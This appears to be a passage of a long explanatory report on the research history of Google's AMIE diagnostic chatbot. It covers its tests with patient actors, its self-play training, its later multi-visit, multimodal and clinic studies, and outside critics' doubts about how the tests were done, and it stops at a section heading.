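# Google's AMIE, from patient actors to a real clinic: the research history, the 2026 feasibility study and the trials to follow

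## What AMIE is and how medical conversations are tested

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a research chatbot from Google that interviews people about their symptoms and suggests possible causes. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) first tested it in text chats with actors trained to play patients from written cases, and Google's next studies of AMIE's conversations also used actors. Between April and November 2025, AMIE interviewed 100 real patients of a primary care clinic in Boston in the days before their appointments, while a physician watched every chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in March 2026 as a preprint, a paper posted before independent reviewers have checked it. In October, Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study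 in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* that the medical journal The Lancet had published the study after peer review.

The work responds to a shortage of primary care doctors, which Brodeur and colleagues say affects virtually every country. If a system can take a patient's history before the visit, the doctor may have more time to examine and advise them. AMIE remains experimental, and Google has kept AMIE's code and instructions private, mainly because of the risks of unmonitored medical use.

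### What happens in a conversation

AMIE first asks who the patient is and what the problem is, then takes a history. History taking is the part of a medical visit in which a clinician asks about symptoms, past illness, medicines and circumstances such as family or work. Doctors rely on it heavily, and Tu and colleagues cite a belief that in some settings it alone accounts for 60 to 80% of diagnoses. AMIE bases each question on what the patient has already said and what is still missing, unlike a printed questionnaire, which asks everyone the same questions.

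As it chats, AMIE keeps a separate working file on the patient. The file contains a summary, a list of missing information, a draft plan and a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. Chest pain, for example, can come from the heart or from a strained muscle, and the patient's answer about what brings it on may move one of them up the list. Once it has this list, AMIE asks questions meant to distinguish between the possible conditions. It also tells the patient how it understands the case and invites corrections.

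AMIE names possible diagnoses and next steps only after that. In the Boston clinic, it presented them tentatively, as matters to raise with the clinician at the appointment. It kept answering questions until the patient chose to stop, then wrote a summary for the clinician. Brodeur and colleagues divide this sequence into five phases, each with its own instructions to the underlying model.

A management plan is the tests, treatment and follow-up that a clinician proposes. Plans are harder to mark than diagnoses because an examiner can check a diagnosis against a known answer but has to use judgment to mark a plan. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) points out that two physicians with the same patient and the same information may still decide differently, because so much depends on context.

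*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that can also ask for a photograph of a rash or a tracing of the heartbeat and take it into account. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes the history but gives the patient no individual medical advice, because giving a person an individual diagnosis or treatment plan is a regulated activity for licensed professionals. A physician later reviews its proposed diagnosis and plan, edits them if necessary and decides what to tell the patient.

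The name AMIE covers a line of systems. Each is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own, and Google has changed this base model from study to study. In 2024 it was PaLM 2, which Tu and colleagues fine-tuned, or trained further, on medical questions, transcripts of real visits and invented consultations. The clinic version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, without medical fine-tuning; the researchers adapted it through its instructions and the five-phase structure around it. In August 2026, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presented a version that talks to patients by live video and runs on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 2024 results therefore come from a system that shares a name and some of its design with the clinic version but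 runs on a different model.

### Actors, simulated patients and the exam

Most of the AMIE studies borrow a method that medical schools use to judge whether students can talk to patients, the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE). Candidates move through a series of stations, often eight to twelve. At each one, a patient actor, trained to play a patient from a written case, presents a particular complaint. The candidate has a fixed time for a task such as taking a history or reaching a diagnosis, and an examiner marks the performance on a fixed scale.

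Google's researchers moved the exam online. In the 2024 study, each actor played the same case twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and for no more than 20 minutes each time. Specialist physicians and the actors then rated both consultations. The study was blinded, meaning that neither group knew which consultation was AMIE's. Tu and colleagues based their rating scales partly on those that British medical bodies use to assess doctors. Brodeur and colleagues later used several of the same scales in the clinic, so readers can compare real patients' opinions with those of the actors, allowing for the differences in setting.

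The usual measure of diagnostic accuracy is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries on the list. The score never falls as k grows, so a top-10 score and a top-3 score are not comparable. It also depends on how strictly the examiners match answers. Tu and colleagues accepted exact matches, very close matches and diagnoses "closely related" to the correct one.

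A simulated patient, by contrast, is a language model that receives a written case and answers questions from a model playing the doctor. Google has used simulated patients to train AMIE and, for the clinic study, to adjust its instructions. They are cheap, can run without breaks, and can present rare diseases that few actors will ever rehearse. But Tu and colleagues told theirs to answer honestly, and AMIE played both patient and doctor, so it was practising with its own imitation of how patients talk. The AMIE papers do not always distinguish the terms. Tu and colleagues, for instance, also write "simulated patients" for cases that actors play.

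Patient actors are people who play a scripted patient in the chat. Each case has a correct diagnosis, and the actor knows which symptoms matter to the script. Real patients, as Brodeur and colleagues observe, express themselves in very different ways and present unpredictably. They differ in how well they understand medical language or use a computer, and some are anxious. Their diagnosis also isn't known in advance, so three physicians reviewed the Boston patients' medical records eight weeks after each visit to establish what had been wrong.

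### From written cases to routine use

Researchers ordinarily test a new drug or device in stages, exposing more patients to it as the evidence improves. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, describe a similar sequence for Google's medical AI, from simulation to a small study at one clinic to a randomized study across the United States. Tests on written cases come before these steps, and monitored use in ordinary care would follow.

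In a bench test, AMIE receives a finished case and does not interview a patient. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* tested it on 302 difficult cases from published reports. Twenty clinicians also diagnosed the cases, first unaided and then with either ordinary reference tools or those tools plus AMIE. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise*, gave AMIE and three general cardiologists the written test reports of 204 real heart patients. Palepu, Mahdavi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care*, wrote 50 breast cancer cases for their test. Researchers can learn from such tests whether a system reasons well from facts that somebody else has collected, but not whether it would have asked for those facts.

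Simulation with actors fills that gap. It also lets AMIE and a physician independently interview the same "patient" about the same illness, which is hard to arrange in a clinic. If either misses a heart attack, nobody is harmed, because the patient is an actor. Researchers cannot learn from actors whether sick people will use the system, or what happens to their care when they do.

A feasibility study is a small study of whether something can work in practice. In AMIE's Boston study, the researchers wanted to know whether patients would complete the chat, whether the notes would reach the clinician in time, and how often a supervising physician would have to step in. The study was prospective, which means that the researchers chose their measures first and then followed patients forward, whereas a retrospective study uses existing records. It was also single-arm, which means that every participant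 chatted with AMIE and there was no comparison group of similar patients who went to their appointments without it.

The lack of a controlled comparison limits the conclusions more than the small number of patients does, because nobody can say how many of the visits that went well would have gone equally well without the chatbot. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) write in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that, without such a comparison, the study supports no quantitative claim that AMIE improves on the clinic's normal way of working. The researchers did compare AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the same patients. But those clinicians had access to AMIE's notes, and the comparison covered the quality of the diagnoses and plans, not the patients' health.

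Researchers need a randomized controlled trial to find out whether care with AMIE is better or worse than care without it. These trials randomly assign people to the intervention or to a comparison, usually ordinary care. Random assignment tends to make the groups similar in age, severity of illness and enthusiasm for chatbots, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the intervention. In February 2026, Google announced such a trial with the healthcare provider Included Health, subject to ethics approval.

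Many of the AMIE papers already use the word "randomized", which can mislead. The 2024 actor study randomized whether the actor met AMIE or the physician first. *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the later journal version of the heart study, randomized whether a cardiologist worked with or without AMIE's help. These are sound ways to compare consultations or written assessments, but the randomization didn't affect any patient's treatment, so neither study could detect an effect on patients' health.

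Even after a good trial, hospitals and regulators have reason to keep monitoring a system in routine use. A harm that affects one patient in ten thousand will probably not appear among a few hundred participants, and a hospital may serve people the trial did not include. With software, the maker can also replace the model after the trial ends.

The table lists the main studies in which AMIE held conversations, ordered by month of first publication. PCP means primary care physician in the studies with actors. In the clinic study it means primary care provider, which includes nurse practitioners and doctors still in training.

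| First published | Study | Who played the patient | Medium | Comparison group | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Tu and colleagues | 20 patient actors | Text chat | 20 PCPs | PaLM 2 |
| March 2025 | Palepu and colleagues | Patient actors, three visits per case | Text chat | 21 PCPs | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| May 2025 | Saab and colleagues | 25 patient actors | Text chat with photos, heart tracings and documents | PCPs | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
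| July 2025 | Vedadi and colleagues | Patient actors | Text chat, with a physician's review afterwards | PCPs; nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| March 2026 | Brodeur and colleagues | Nobody: 100 real patients | Text chat before an appointment | None (single-arm) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 2.5 Flash |
| August 2026 | Nagda and colleagues | 15 patient actors | Live video | 10 PCPs on video; AMIE by text chat | Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro |

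Journal versions sometimes differ from the preprints, which explains some conflicting figures in accounts of AMIE. Tu and colleagues' preprint has 149 cases, while the *Nature* version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, has 159. The published heart study uses a different base model from its preprint, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The disease management study, published as *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, still has 100 cases and 21 physicians.

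Google kept using patient actors after AMIE reached the clinic. Vedadi and colleagues published their study while the Boston clinic was still enrolling patients, and the video study came five months after the clinic preprint. Video introduces errors that can't occur in a text chat, such as mistaking which hand a patient has raised. Nagda and colleagues tested for these errors using recorded clips and actors before involving any patients.

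## The 2024 test with patient actors

### Published cases, with no patient

Google's researchers tested AMIE on 302 published cases before it had interviewed anyone. They reported the results in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, which first appeared in late 2023. The cases came from a series that doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital publish in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each report describes a patient and ends with a confirmed diagnosis. The researchers removed the ending and asked AMIE for the ten most likely diagnoses.

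AMIE's list contained the correct diagnosis in 59.1% of the cases. The 20 physicians in the study listed it in 33.6% of cases unaided, 44.4% after using search engines and reference works, and 51.7% after consulting AMIE, although they had access to scans and tables that AMIE did not. Physicians using AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone, and the researchers suggest that they tended to hold on to the list they had first written unaided. The researchers also checked whether the case reports had appeared in the text used to train AMIE's base model. In the 56 cases with no sign of overlap, AMIE's list contained the correct diagnosis 55.4% of the time.

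The study did not test whether AMIE could collect the facts. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* acknowledges that these reports are puzzles with enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer, and that nobody has such a concise and complete account when a patient first arrives. The cases are also unusually hard, so the scores are little guide to how AMIE would do on the common complaints doctors usually see.

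Later work suggests that it matters whether a model is given a finished case or an unfinished one. In April 2026, researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham published a test of 21 general-purpose language models. The models received 29 standardized cases in stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that they named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had comprehensive data, but failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis. The researchers tested publicly available models during 2025, not AMIE.

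### Practising on simulated patients

Karthikesalingam and Natarajan announced the conversational version in *AMIE* on 12 January 2024. It used the same base model as the case-report version, PaLM 2, but the earlier version had been trained on only 218 medical dialogues. Tu and colleagues trained the new one on about 89,000 of the 98,919 transcripts they had of American clinic visits, along with medical exam questions and summaries of hospital notes.

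Even that many transcripts left gaps. They covered 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, a small part of medicine, and they were full of slang, interruptions and references to things that a reader of the transcript cannot see. The researchers therefore had AMIE invent consultations and learn from those too. This method is called self-play, after game programs that improve by playing against themselves. It worked as follows:

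1. For each medical condition, the system retrieved 60 passages from the web about who gets it, what the symptoms are and how doctors treat it. PaLM 2 discarded the irrelevant passages, and AMIE turned the rest into a written case with a diagnosis and a management plan.
2. Three copies of AMIE acted out the consultation. One played the patient from the written case. Another played the doctor, who knew nothing about the patient, and a third decided when the conversation had come to an end.
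3. A fourth copy, the critic, read the conversation. It knew the correct diagnosis and suggested improvements, for instance if the doctor had repeated a question, shown little empathy or failed to narrow down the possible causes.
4. The doctor copy started again from the beginning with the same patient, with the earlier conversation and the criticism in its input. The researchers ran this correction twice.
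5. They discarded conversations in which AMIE had not reached the correct diagnosis and trained it further on the others. The new version then went through the whole process again.

Tu and colleagues call the repeated correction of one conversation the inner loop and the repeated retraining the outer loop. Each round of retraining used 11,686 invented conversations, four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones.

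The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the *Nature* version of the study, gives the example of a 55-year-old data entry clerk with numbness in her right hand. The diagnosis is carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve in the wrist. In the first conversation, the doctor copy asked in general terms about weakness and neck pain. The critic advised it to ask which fingers were weak and whether moving the neck changed the symptoms, and it did so in the second conversation.

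The second attempt has other faults. The doctor copy asks which fingers are weak before the patient has mentioned any weakness, presumably because the first conversation was still in its input. The second attempt also omits the earlier advice to see someone in person if the patient's hand did not improve within four to six weeks. The researchers point out that the critic missed a more basic fault, since the main recommendation should have been an examination by a physician.

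Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist who was already publishing on medical diagnosis in the 1970s, reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He had expected a system that relied on its own judgment to train itself to "go off the rails", and was surprised that it had not. Tu and colleagues replied that each invented case came with a known diagnosis, so they could automatically check whether AMIE had found it and discard the failures. But empathy and professionalism have no correct answer, so the critic could judge them only by criteria that clinicians on the team had written.

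The direct evidence that the criticism helped is modest. The researchers compared 1,142 simulated conversations before and after one round of criticism, and the later ones scored better on four scales. AMIE did the scoring itself, but the result is more credible because its rankings of the actor consultations had agreed with the specialists' rankings about as well as the specialists agreed with one another. The comparison covered only simulated conversations, so it does not show how much self-play added to AMIE's accuracy with people.

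The invented conversations were also shorter than real ones, averaging 21 turns against 150 in the transcripts of clinic visits. Tu and colleagues expected a difference because they had designed the practice conversations to resemble text chat, and people say more in person. They also made every practice conversation end in a diagnosis and a plan, which they concede is unrealistic for some conditions.

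When AMIE talked to the actors, it produced each reply in three steps. First it updated its notes on the patient, including the differential diagnosis, and assessed its confidence and how urgent the problem might be. Then it drafted a reply with more questions or, if necessary, advice to go to an emergency room. Finally it revised the draft to correct factual errors, remove repetition and make the tone more considerate.

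### How the exam worked

The published exam had 159 cases, of which 75 were from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from Britain. Ten of the 20 actors and ten of the 20 PCPs were in India, and the rest were in Canada. According to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the PCPs had a median of seven years' experience after residency. The actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners who knew this type of exam, so they had more medical knowledge than most patients.

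After each chat, AMIE or the PCP filled in a form, listing three to ten possible diagnoses, recommending tests and treatment, and judging whether the patient needed an in-person or video visit. The researchers had told both not to reveal whether they were human.

Three specialists then rated each case on 32 scales. The researchers chose them from a pool of 33 to match its field and region. The scales covered how well AMIE or the PCP had taken the history, explained things, shown empathy, and chosen tests and treatment. The actors used a separate 26 scales. Most of their questions came from a questionnaire that British doctors give patients when renewing their licence to practise, or from a review of good communication in medicine.

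AMIE and a PCP each interviewed the same patient actor in all 159 cases, so neither could score higher by getting easier patients. This makes the comparison more sensitive than if each had seen different patients. An actor might tell the story better the second time, so the researchers randomized the order.

The written cases also gave the specialists an answer key with the correct diagnosis, other acceptable diagnoses and, for many cases, the tests a good doctor would order. For a patient who coughs up blood, for example, one of the British case packs lists a chest X-ray, a CT scan, a breathing test and a look into the airways with a camera.

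The drawback of this convenience was that almost every case in the original exam involved a disease. An anonymous reviewer of Tu and colleagues' paper called this its greatest limitation. The reviewer wrote that in primary care, well over 80% of the work of assessing new symptoms is ruling out disease. A system biased towards diagnosing disease could score very well in such an exam and then send healthy people for unnecessary tests. The reviewer also objected to using specialists as examiners, because they mostly see patients who are ill.

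In the preprint, only one specialist had marked each case. After the review, the researchers had three mark every case, though the examiners were still specialists. They also added ten cases in which the patient had no new disease of concern, such as constipation that had already cleared up. AMIE's lists scored higher than the PCPs' on these cases too, but the difference was not statistically significant, and ten cases are too few to answer the reviewer's point.

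Actors also describe their symptoms more clearly than many patients do. To see how much this mattered, the researchers had a language model play all 159 patients with seven personalities. AMIE's accuracy did not change significantly with talkative or worried patients. It fell somewhat with patients who were angry, easily offended or prone to exaggerate, and most with patients who spoke poor English. The reviewer would accept the paper only if it included that last result. These patients were also simulated, so the drop may be larger or smaller with real people, but it is a clear warning for any clinic whose patients speak many languages.

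### Who found the right diagnosis

AMIE was more accurate than the PCPs at every list length from top-1 to top-10, according to the specialists' ratings. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* plots the scores as curves and gives p-values instead of percentages. The p-value for top-1 accuracy was 0.0017, so if AMIE and the PCPs were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in fewer than two of every thousand such studies.

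AMIE usually gave ten diagnoses, while the PCPs gave an average of 5.36. A longer list has more chances to include the right answer, so the top-10 comparison favours AMIE. But AMIE was also ahead on top-1, top-2 and top-3 accuracy, where list length makes no difference because every PCP named at least three diagnoses. It was still ahead when the researchers counted only exact matches with the correct diagnosis.

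AMIE's lead varied by specialty. It was statistically significant at every list length for respiratory and internal medicine cases, but only for the longer lists in neurology. The difference was not significant in cardiology, gastroenterology, or the combined group of obstetrics, gynaecology and urology, and in that combined group AMIE scored lower than the PCPs. Each field had only 15 to 33 cases, too few to show where AMIE is strong or weak. The study included no psychiatric patients or children.

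AMIE could have outperformed the PCPs because it asked better questions or because it made better use of the answers. To find out which, the researchers had AMIE diagnose the patients from transcripts of the PCPs' chats, and it did about as well as it had from its own. The actors had also typed about as many words to AMIE as to the PCPs. The researchers conclude that AMIE and the PCPs were about equally good at getting information from patients and that AMIE was better at interpreting it. The result is awkward because AMIE's main job in the clinic would be to take the history, and the exam found no advantage in that.

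For this comparison, the researchers replaced the specialists with Med-PaLM 2, another Google model, which checked each diagnosis against the answer key. With this automatic marking, AMIE's lead over the PCPs was significant only from top-4 upwards, where the PCPs' shorter lists begin to put them at a disadvantage. The evidence that AMIE reasoned better than the PCPs therefore comes mainly from the specialists' marks. AMIE's lead in diagnosis has no bearing on the finding that it gathered information about as well as the PCPs did.

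One pair of chats in the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* shows what the difference could look like. The patient is a 45-year-old smoker who had pressure in her chest for 20 minutes while walking home. The PCP asked more questions than AMIE, including about breathlessness, palpitations and faintness. The PCP put a serious heart problem first on a list of five possible diagnoses, and AMIE put a heart problem first on a list of ten. The PCP told the patient to go to the emergency room if the pain came back, whereas AMIE told her to get examined immediately and explained which tests to expect. AMIE's advice was safer here, though it was based on a shorter history. AMIE had also told her that 45 was relatively young for heart problems, "which is reassuring", before asking about smoking or her family.

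### How the conversations scored

The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the PCPs on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. In the preprint, the figures were 28 of 32 and 24 of 26. These counts don't measure how far ahead AMIE was, and many of the scales overlap, so a doctor who seems attentive will probably score well on empathy, politeness and listening.

Both scales on which the specialists found no significant difference matter for safety. One was whether AMIE or the PCP had correctly judged if the patient needed to be seen in person or by video. The other was whether the answers were free of confabulation, meaning statements that were false or referred to things the patient had never said. The only scale on which the actors' ratings did not differ significantly was how well AMIE or the PCP acknowledged mistakes, which applied in only 46 cases.

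The specialists agreed well with one another on most scales. They agreed least on how well AMIE and the PCPs had asked about medicines, one of the things a clinic would most want a pre-visit interview to get right.

The actors' ratings need more caution because the actors were not ill. The researchers argue that this matters little for questions like whether the doctor was polite, but more for whether the doctor put the patient at ease, since someone in pain may experience the same words differently.

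The blinding may also have worked poorly. AMIE wrote much longer and more orderly messages than the PCPs, and Tu and colleagues accept that this limited the blinding. Szolovits pointed out that the researchers could have asked the actors to guess whether they were talking to a physician or to AMIE. Without those guesses, readers can't tell whether a liking for chatbots or a distrust of them affected the scores. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors.

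### Did text chat handicap the physicians?

The main objection to the comparison is that its text-chat format favored AMIE. AMIE had trained on thousands of typed consultations, while the PCPs had two practice sessions. Physicians normally take a history in person, by telephone or by video, and use written messages for things like repeat prescriptions and test results. In a chat they can't hear that a patient is short of breath or see where it hurts. Szolovits doubted that typing in turns would be a natural way for patients to communicate either, except in very limited circumstances.

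*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* concedes much of this. The researchers chose text because people mostly use language models that way and many patients already message their clinicians. They consider the comparison fair in that both sides had the same restriction. But they accept that the PCPs might have done better with proper training in the format, and that the exam does not represent the quality of ordinary consultations, including remote ones.

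The experiment with the transcripts addresses part of the objection for diagnosis. If typing had kept the PCPs from getting the patient's story, AMIE should have done worse with their transcripts than with its own, but it did not. The PCPs also entered their diagnoses on a form after the chat, when slow typing mattered less. The experiment can't measure how much the unfamiliar format distracted them from thinking about the case, or what they would have noticed if they had seen the patient. Saab and colleagues later let actors send photographs and test results, which restores a little of the information that text leaves out.

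The objection is much stronger against the ratings for empathy and communication. AMIE can write several careful paragraphs in moments, while a physician has to type every reply within a 20-minute consultation. The researchers suggest that AMIE's longer replies may have seemed to take more time, and they cite evidence that patients are more satisfied when their physician spends longer with them. Some of AMIE's lead may therefore come from typing speed. A physician who seems curt in a chat may also be warm in person, which this exam could not test.

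Tu and colleagues propose testing whether physicians improve as they get used to chat. In 2026, Nagda and colleagues instead had PCPs see the actors by video, which was more familiar to them.

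## Later simulations: specialist cases, treatment, images, oversight and video

In the 2024 exam, AMIE met each patient once, worked only from typed text, and gave its opinion without a physician checking it. Google's researchers worked on these gaps one at a time over the next two and a half years, building versions of AMIE that follow a patient over several visits, read photographs and test results, leave medical advice to a physician, or talk by live video. Actors played the patients in the exams of all four versions.

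The bench tests on heart disease and breast cancer came first, in 2024. Palepu and colleagues report that AMIE's help improved the cardiologists' management in 64% of the heart cases and made it worse in 3%. AMIE was good at detecting possible disease, and the cardiologists recognised its false alarms well. Nagda and colleagues describe AMIE's breast cancer plans as comparable to those of oncology fellows, doctors training in the specialty.

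### Treatment over several visits

After choosing a treatment, a doctor has to see whether it works, read new test results and change the plan if necessary. The 2024 exam could not test this because each case ended after one chat. Palepu and colleagues add that the earlier AMIE's advice could be too vague to act on, such as recommending an antibiotic without naming the drug, dose or duration.

They therefore divided AMIE into two agents, which are language models with separate tasks and instructions. The dialogue agent talks to the patient and answers within seconds, while the management agent spends longer on the plan. Both share a record of the patient, which AMIE keeps from one visit to the next.

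The management agent works from a library of 627 clinical guidelines. Most come from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, a British public body, and the rest from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. The library is about five times too long for the model to read at once, so the agent has to choose. It makes a plan as follows:

1. It writes up to five search queries about the patient and compares them with summaries of the guidelines. On average, it selects six complete documents.
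2. Meanwhile, it drafts four plans without looking at any guidelines.
3. It reads the selected guidelines and merges the drafts into one plan. The software makes it work in a fixed order: first analyse the patient, then set goals, then list tests and treatments with references to the guidelines.

All this takes about 80 seconds, according to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, the *Nature* version. The conversation continues in the meantime, so the plan may be a few messages out of date. AMIE writes a final plan after the chat ends.

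Medical exam organisations in Canada and India wrote 100 cases for the test, 20 in each of five specialty groups. Every case had three visits. At the second and third, the actor brought new test results and described how the symptoms had changed and whether the treatment had worked. In many cases, the patient had more than one illness or did not tell the whole truth.

Each actor played the same case with AMIE and with one of 21 PCPs, in random order. The same PCP saw the patient at all three visits and could consult the same guidelines as AMIE. Ten specialists marked the results. The chats usually took place about two days apart, even when weeks or months passed between visits in the case. Palepu and colleagues think this probably helped the PCPs, who had less time to forget the patient.

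The specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate at 88% of first visits, compared with 74% for the PCPs. At the two later visits, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The specialists found AMIE's treatment recommendations precise enough in 94% of first visits and about 90% of later ones, while the PCPs scored between 67% and 70%. AMIE's treatments also agreed with the guidelines more often at every visit. The PCPs were three or four percentage points better at avoiding inappropriate tests at the later visits, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

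Palepu and colleagues call AMIE's plans "non-inferior" to the PCPs'. In clinical trials, this usually means that researchers set a limit beforehand on how much worse a treatment could acceptably be, then ruled out a larger gap. The preprint's statistics section describes only tests for a difference and gives no such limit. A safer claim is that the PCPs were not significantly better on any measure.

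One of the preprint's statistically significant results also looks wrong. AMIE scored 100% and the PCPs 98% for recommending suitable follow-up at the first visit, with a p-value below 0.001. A difference of two cases in a hundred cannot produce such a small p-value with the test the researchers used. A referee queried the figure in the *Peer Review File* (2026), the reviewers' reports to *Nature*.

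The exam covered prescribing only as part of a wider plan, so the researchers wrote a separate test about medicines, called RxQA. It has 600 multiple-choice questions based on American and British drug information. Three PCPs in each country answered them with and without the relevant drug label, while AMIE had to find the label itself.

On the questions that pharmacists had rated as harder, AMIE scored 57.9% and the PCPs 47.8% with access to drug information, and 50.6% and 41.5% without it. The differences on the easier questions were not significant. Both made many errors even on the easier questions with the information available, where AMIE got about a quarter wrong and the PCPs about a third.

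A *Nature* referee asked whether the test favoured AMIE, because Gemini 1.5 Flash, AMIE's base model, had drafted the questions. The researchers had kept only questions that Gemini could answer with the label but not without it. This probably raised AMIE's score with the label and lowered its score without it. Pharmacists then revised the questions, which may have reduced both effects. The scores don't measure safe prescribing, since physicians normally have pharmacists and ordering software to catch mistakes.

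### Doubts about the multi-visit exam

*Nature* published the study in June 2026, 15 months after the preprint. Schaekermann (2026) presented it in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* as a move from one-off diagnostic conversations to long-term care. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), AMIE and another system, MIRA, perform at least as well as physicians. Several outside scientists were more cautious about how much an exam with actors can show.

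In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, questioned the standard of comparison. Google's researchers had designed AMIE to find and follow guidelines, and the specialists marked it partly on how well it did so, but physicians do not have to follow guidelines so closely. Jacko also noted that many of AMIE's gains were in how precise and complete its plans were, not in whether they were clinically correct. The scores support this, since AMIE kept its lead in precision after its lead in overall appropriateness had faded. The guidelines were also British, while the PCPs worked in Canada and India.

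One of the referees, who had asked to see the conversations, was worried about how the PCPs performed. In a rheumatoid arthritis case, the PCP jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. The referee showed the chat to other physicians, who were also concerned. The PCP in another case behaved much more like a real doctor. Two conversations are too few to judge 21 PCPs, but if many of them did worse than they would in practice, matching them is weaker evidence of AMIE's ability.

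The same referee called a sample case about a rare adrenal tumour "really contrived", because the disease seldom presents so obviously. AMIE's plan for that case still omitted genetic testing and did not explicitly consider whether the patient's blood pressure was already an emergency, according to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. The referee also tried AMIE and found it slow, with many questions that were more like a medical student's than those of a doctor narrowing down a diagnosis.

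Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at the University of Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that real patients may not realise that some of their experiences are symptoms. Patient actors, by contrast, have scripts that list their symptoms. Oliver has received consultancy fees from Google DeepMind for other work.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield contrasted the paper with the Boston clinic study, in which the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. In Xing's view, the new paper went back to simulation without addressing that result. But Palepu and colleagues had posted the exam results in March 2025, before the clinic enrolled its first patient, so they had not gone back to simulation after the clinic study. The criticism that the paper doesn't address the clinic result is fairer. The supplement to the *Nature* version describes the clinic study, but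 it mentions only that the plans were similar in appropriateness and safety, and leaves out practicality and cost.

Xing also doubted that AMIE's design explained its scores, because general-purpose models with no clinical training had done about as well on one of the paper's tests. A *Nature* referee had raised the same question. For the published version, the researchers compared several models and designs by re-creating the exam with AI in every role. This comparison can suggest which parts of AMIE matter, but it resembles a clinic even less than an exam with actors does.

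### Photographs, heart tracings and documents

A patient who types a description of a rash or copies out a blood test may leave out an important detail. Saab and colleagues therefore built a version of AMIE that can ask for a photo of the rash or the test report itself. The clinic version was developed from this one, so how it conducts a conversation matters more for the Boston study than its scores.

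The conversation has three phases. In the first, AMIE takes the history and updates its working file, including a differential diagnosis that it does not yet show the patient. The software then uses the base model to judge whether AMIE has enough information to move on.

If it does not, AMIE asks about one of the gaps and may request a picture. It asks a patient with a rash for a photograph, and perhaps for a second one from another angle or in better light. It may ask a patient with heart symptoms for an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, if they have one. When the picture arrives, AMIE first has to describe it, noting the shape, colour and spread of a rash, or the rate and rhythm on an ECG. The description then becomes part of the record on which AMIE bases its next questions.

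In the second phase, AMIE asks questions that could support or weaken the leading diagnoses. It then presents five to ten possible diagnoses with the evidence for each, followed by a plan. The third phase is for the patient's questions. Saab and colleagues see a risk in this fixed order because a patient may mention an allergy only after hearing the plan, when AMIE is no longer gathering information.

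To see whether the phases helped, the researchers had AMIE interview simulated patients with and without them, and a language model marked the results. With the phases, AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 98% of cases with clinical documents, up from 89%, and in 28% of cases with ECGs, up from 20%. The ECG score was still low because the base model was poor at reading ECGs, which the phases could not make up for.

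The researchers also tried training the model further on medical material. It improved at some tasks, such as reading ECGs, but its management plans became less appropriate, so they used the general-purpose model instead.

The exam with actors had 105 cases. The skin photographs and ECGs came from public collections, and the exam organisations invented the documents. The researchers chose ambiguous images and wrote the histories so that both the picture and the conversation would be needed. For half the ECG and document cases, they photographed the material on a computer screen to imitate patients' phone photos.

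AMIE was more accurate than the 19 PCPs overall. When Saab and colleagues analysed each type of material separately, its lead was significant for documents but not for skin photographs or ECGs, possibly because there were too few cases of each. Specialists also rated AMIE higher on seven of nine scales for handling the material and on 29 of 32 other scales. Poor images lowered AMIE's accuracy less than the PCPs'. Both AMIE and the PCPs sometimes reported findings that were not in the picture, with no significant difference between them.

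The actors thought AMIE explained the pictures better than the PCPs did. In one skin case, AMIE described the photographs and connected them with what the patient had said earlier. The PCP evidently used the photographs too but never mentioned them, so the patient could not tell whether the doctor had looked at the right spot. Describing the photographs is an advantage in a chat, though a physician on a video call could point to the spot.

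Many of the images showed real patients' skin or heartbeats, which made them the least artificial part of the exam. The accompanying stories were invented afterwards to fit the images, and Saab and colleagues acknowledge that they may not match what had happened to those patients. The actors also had the files ready to upload, whereas a patient at home has to find the right document or photograph a hard-to-reach rash.

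### A physician's review after the chat

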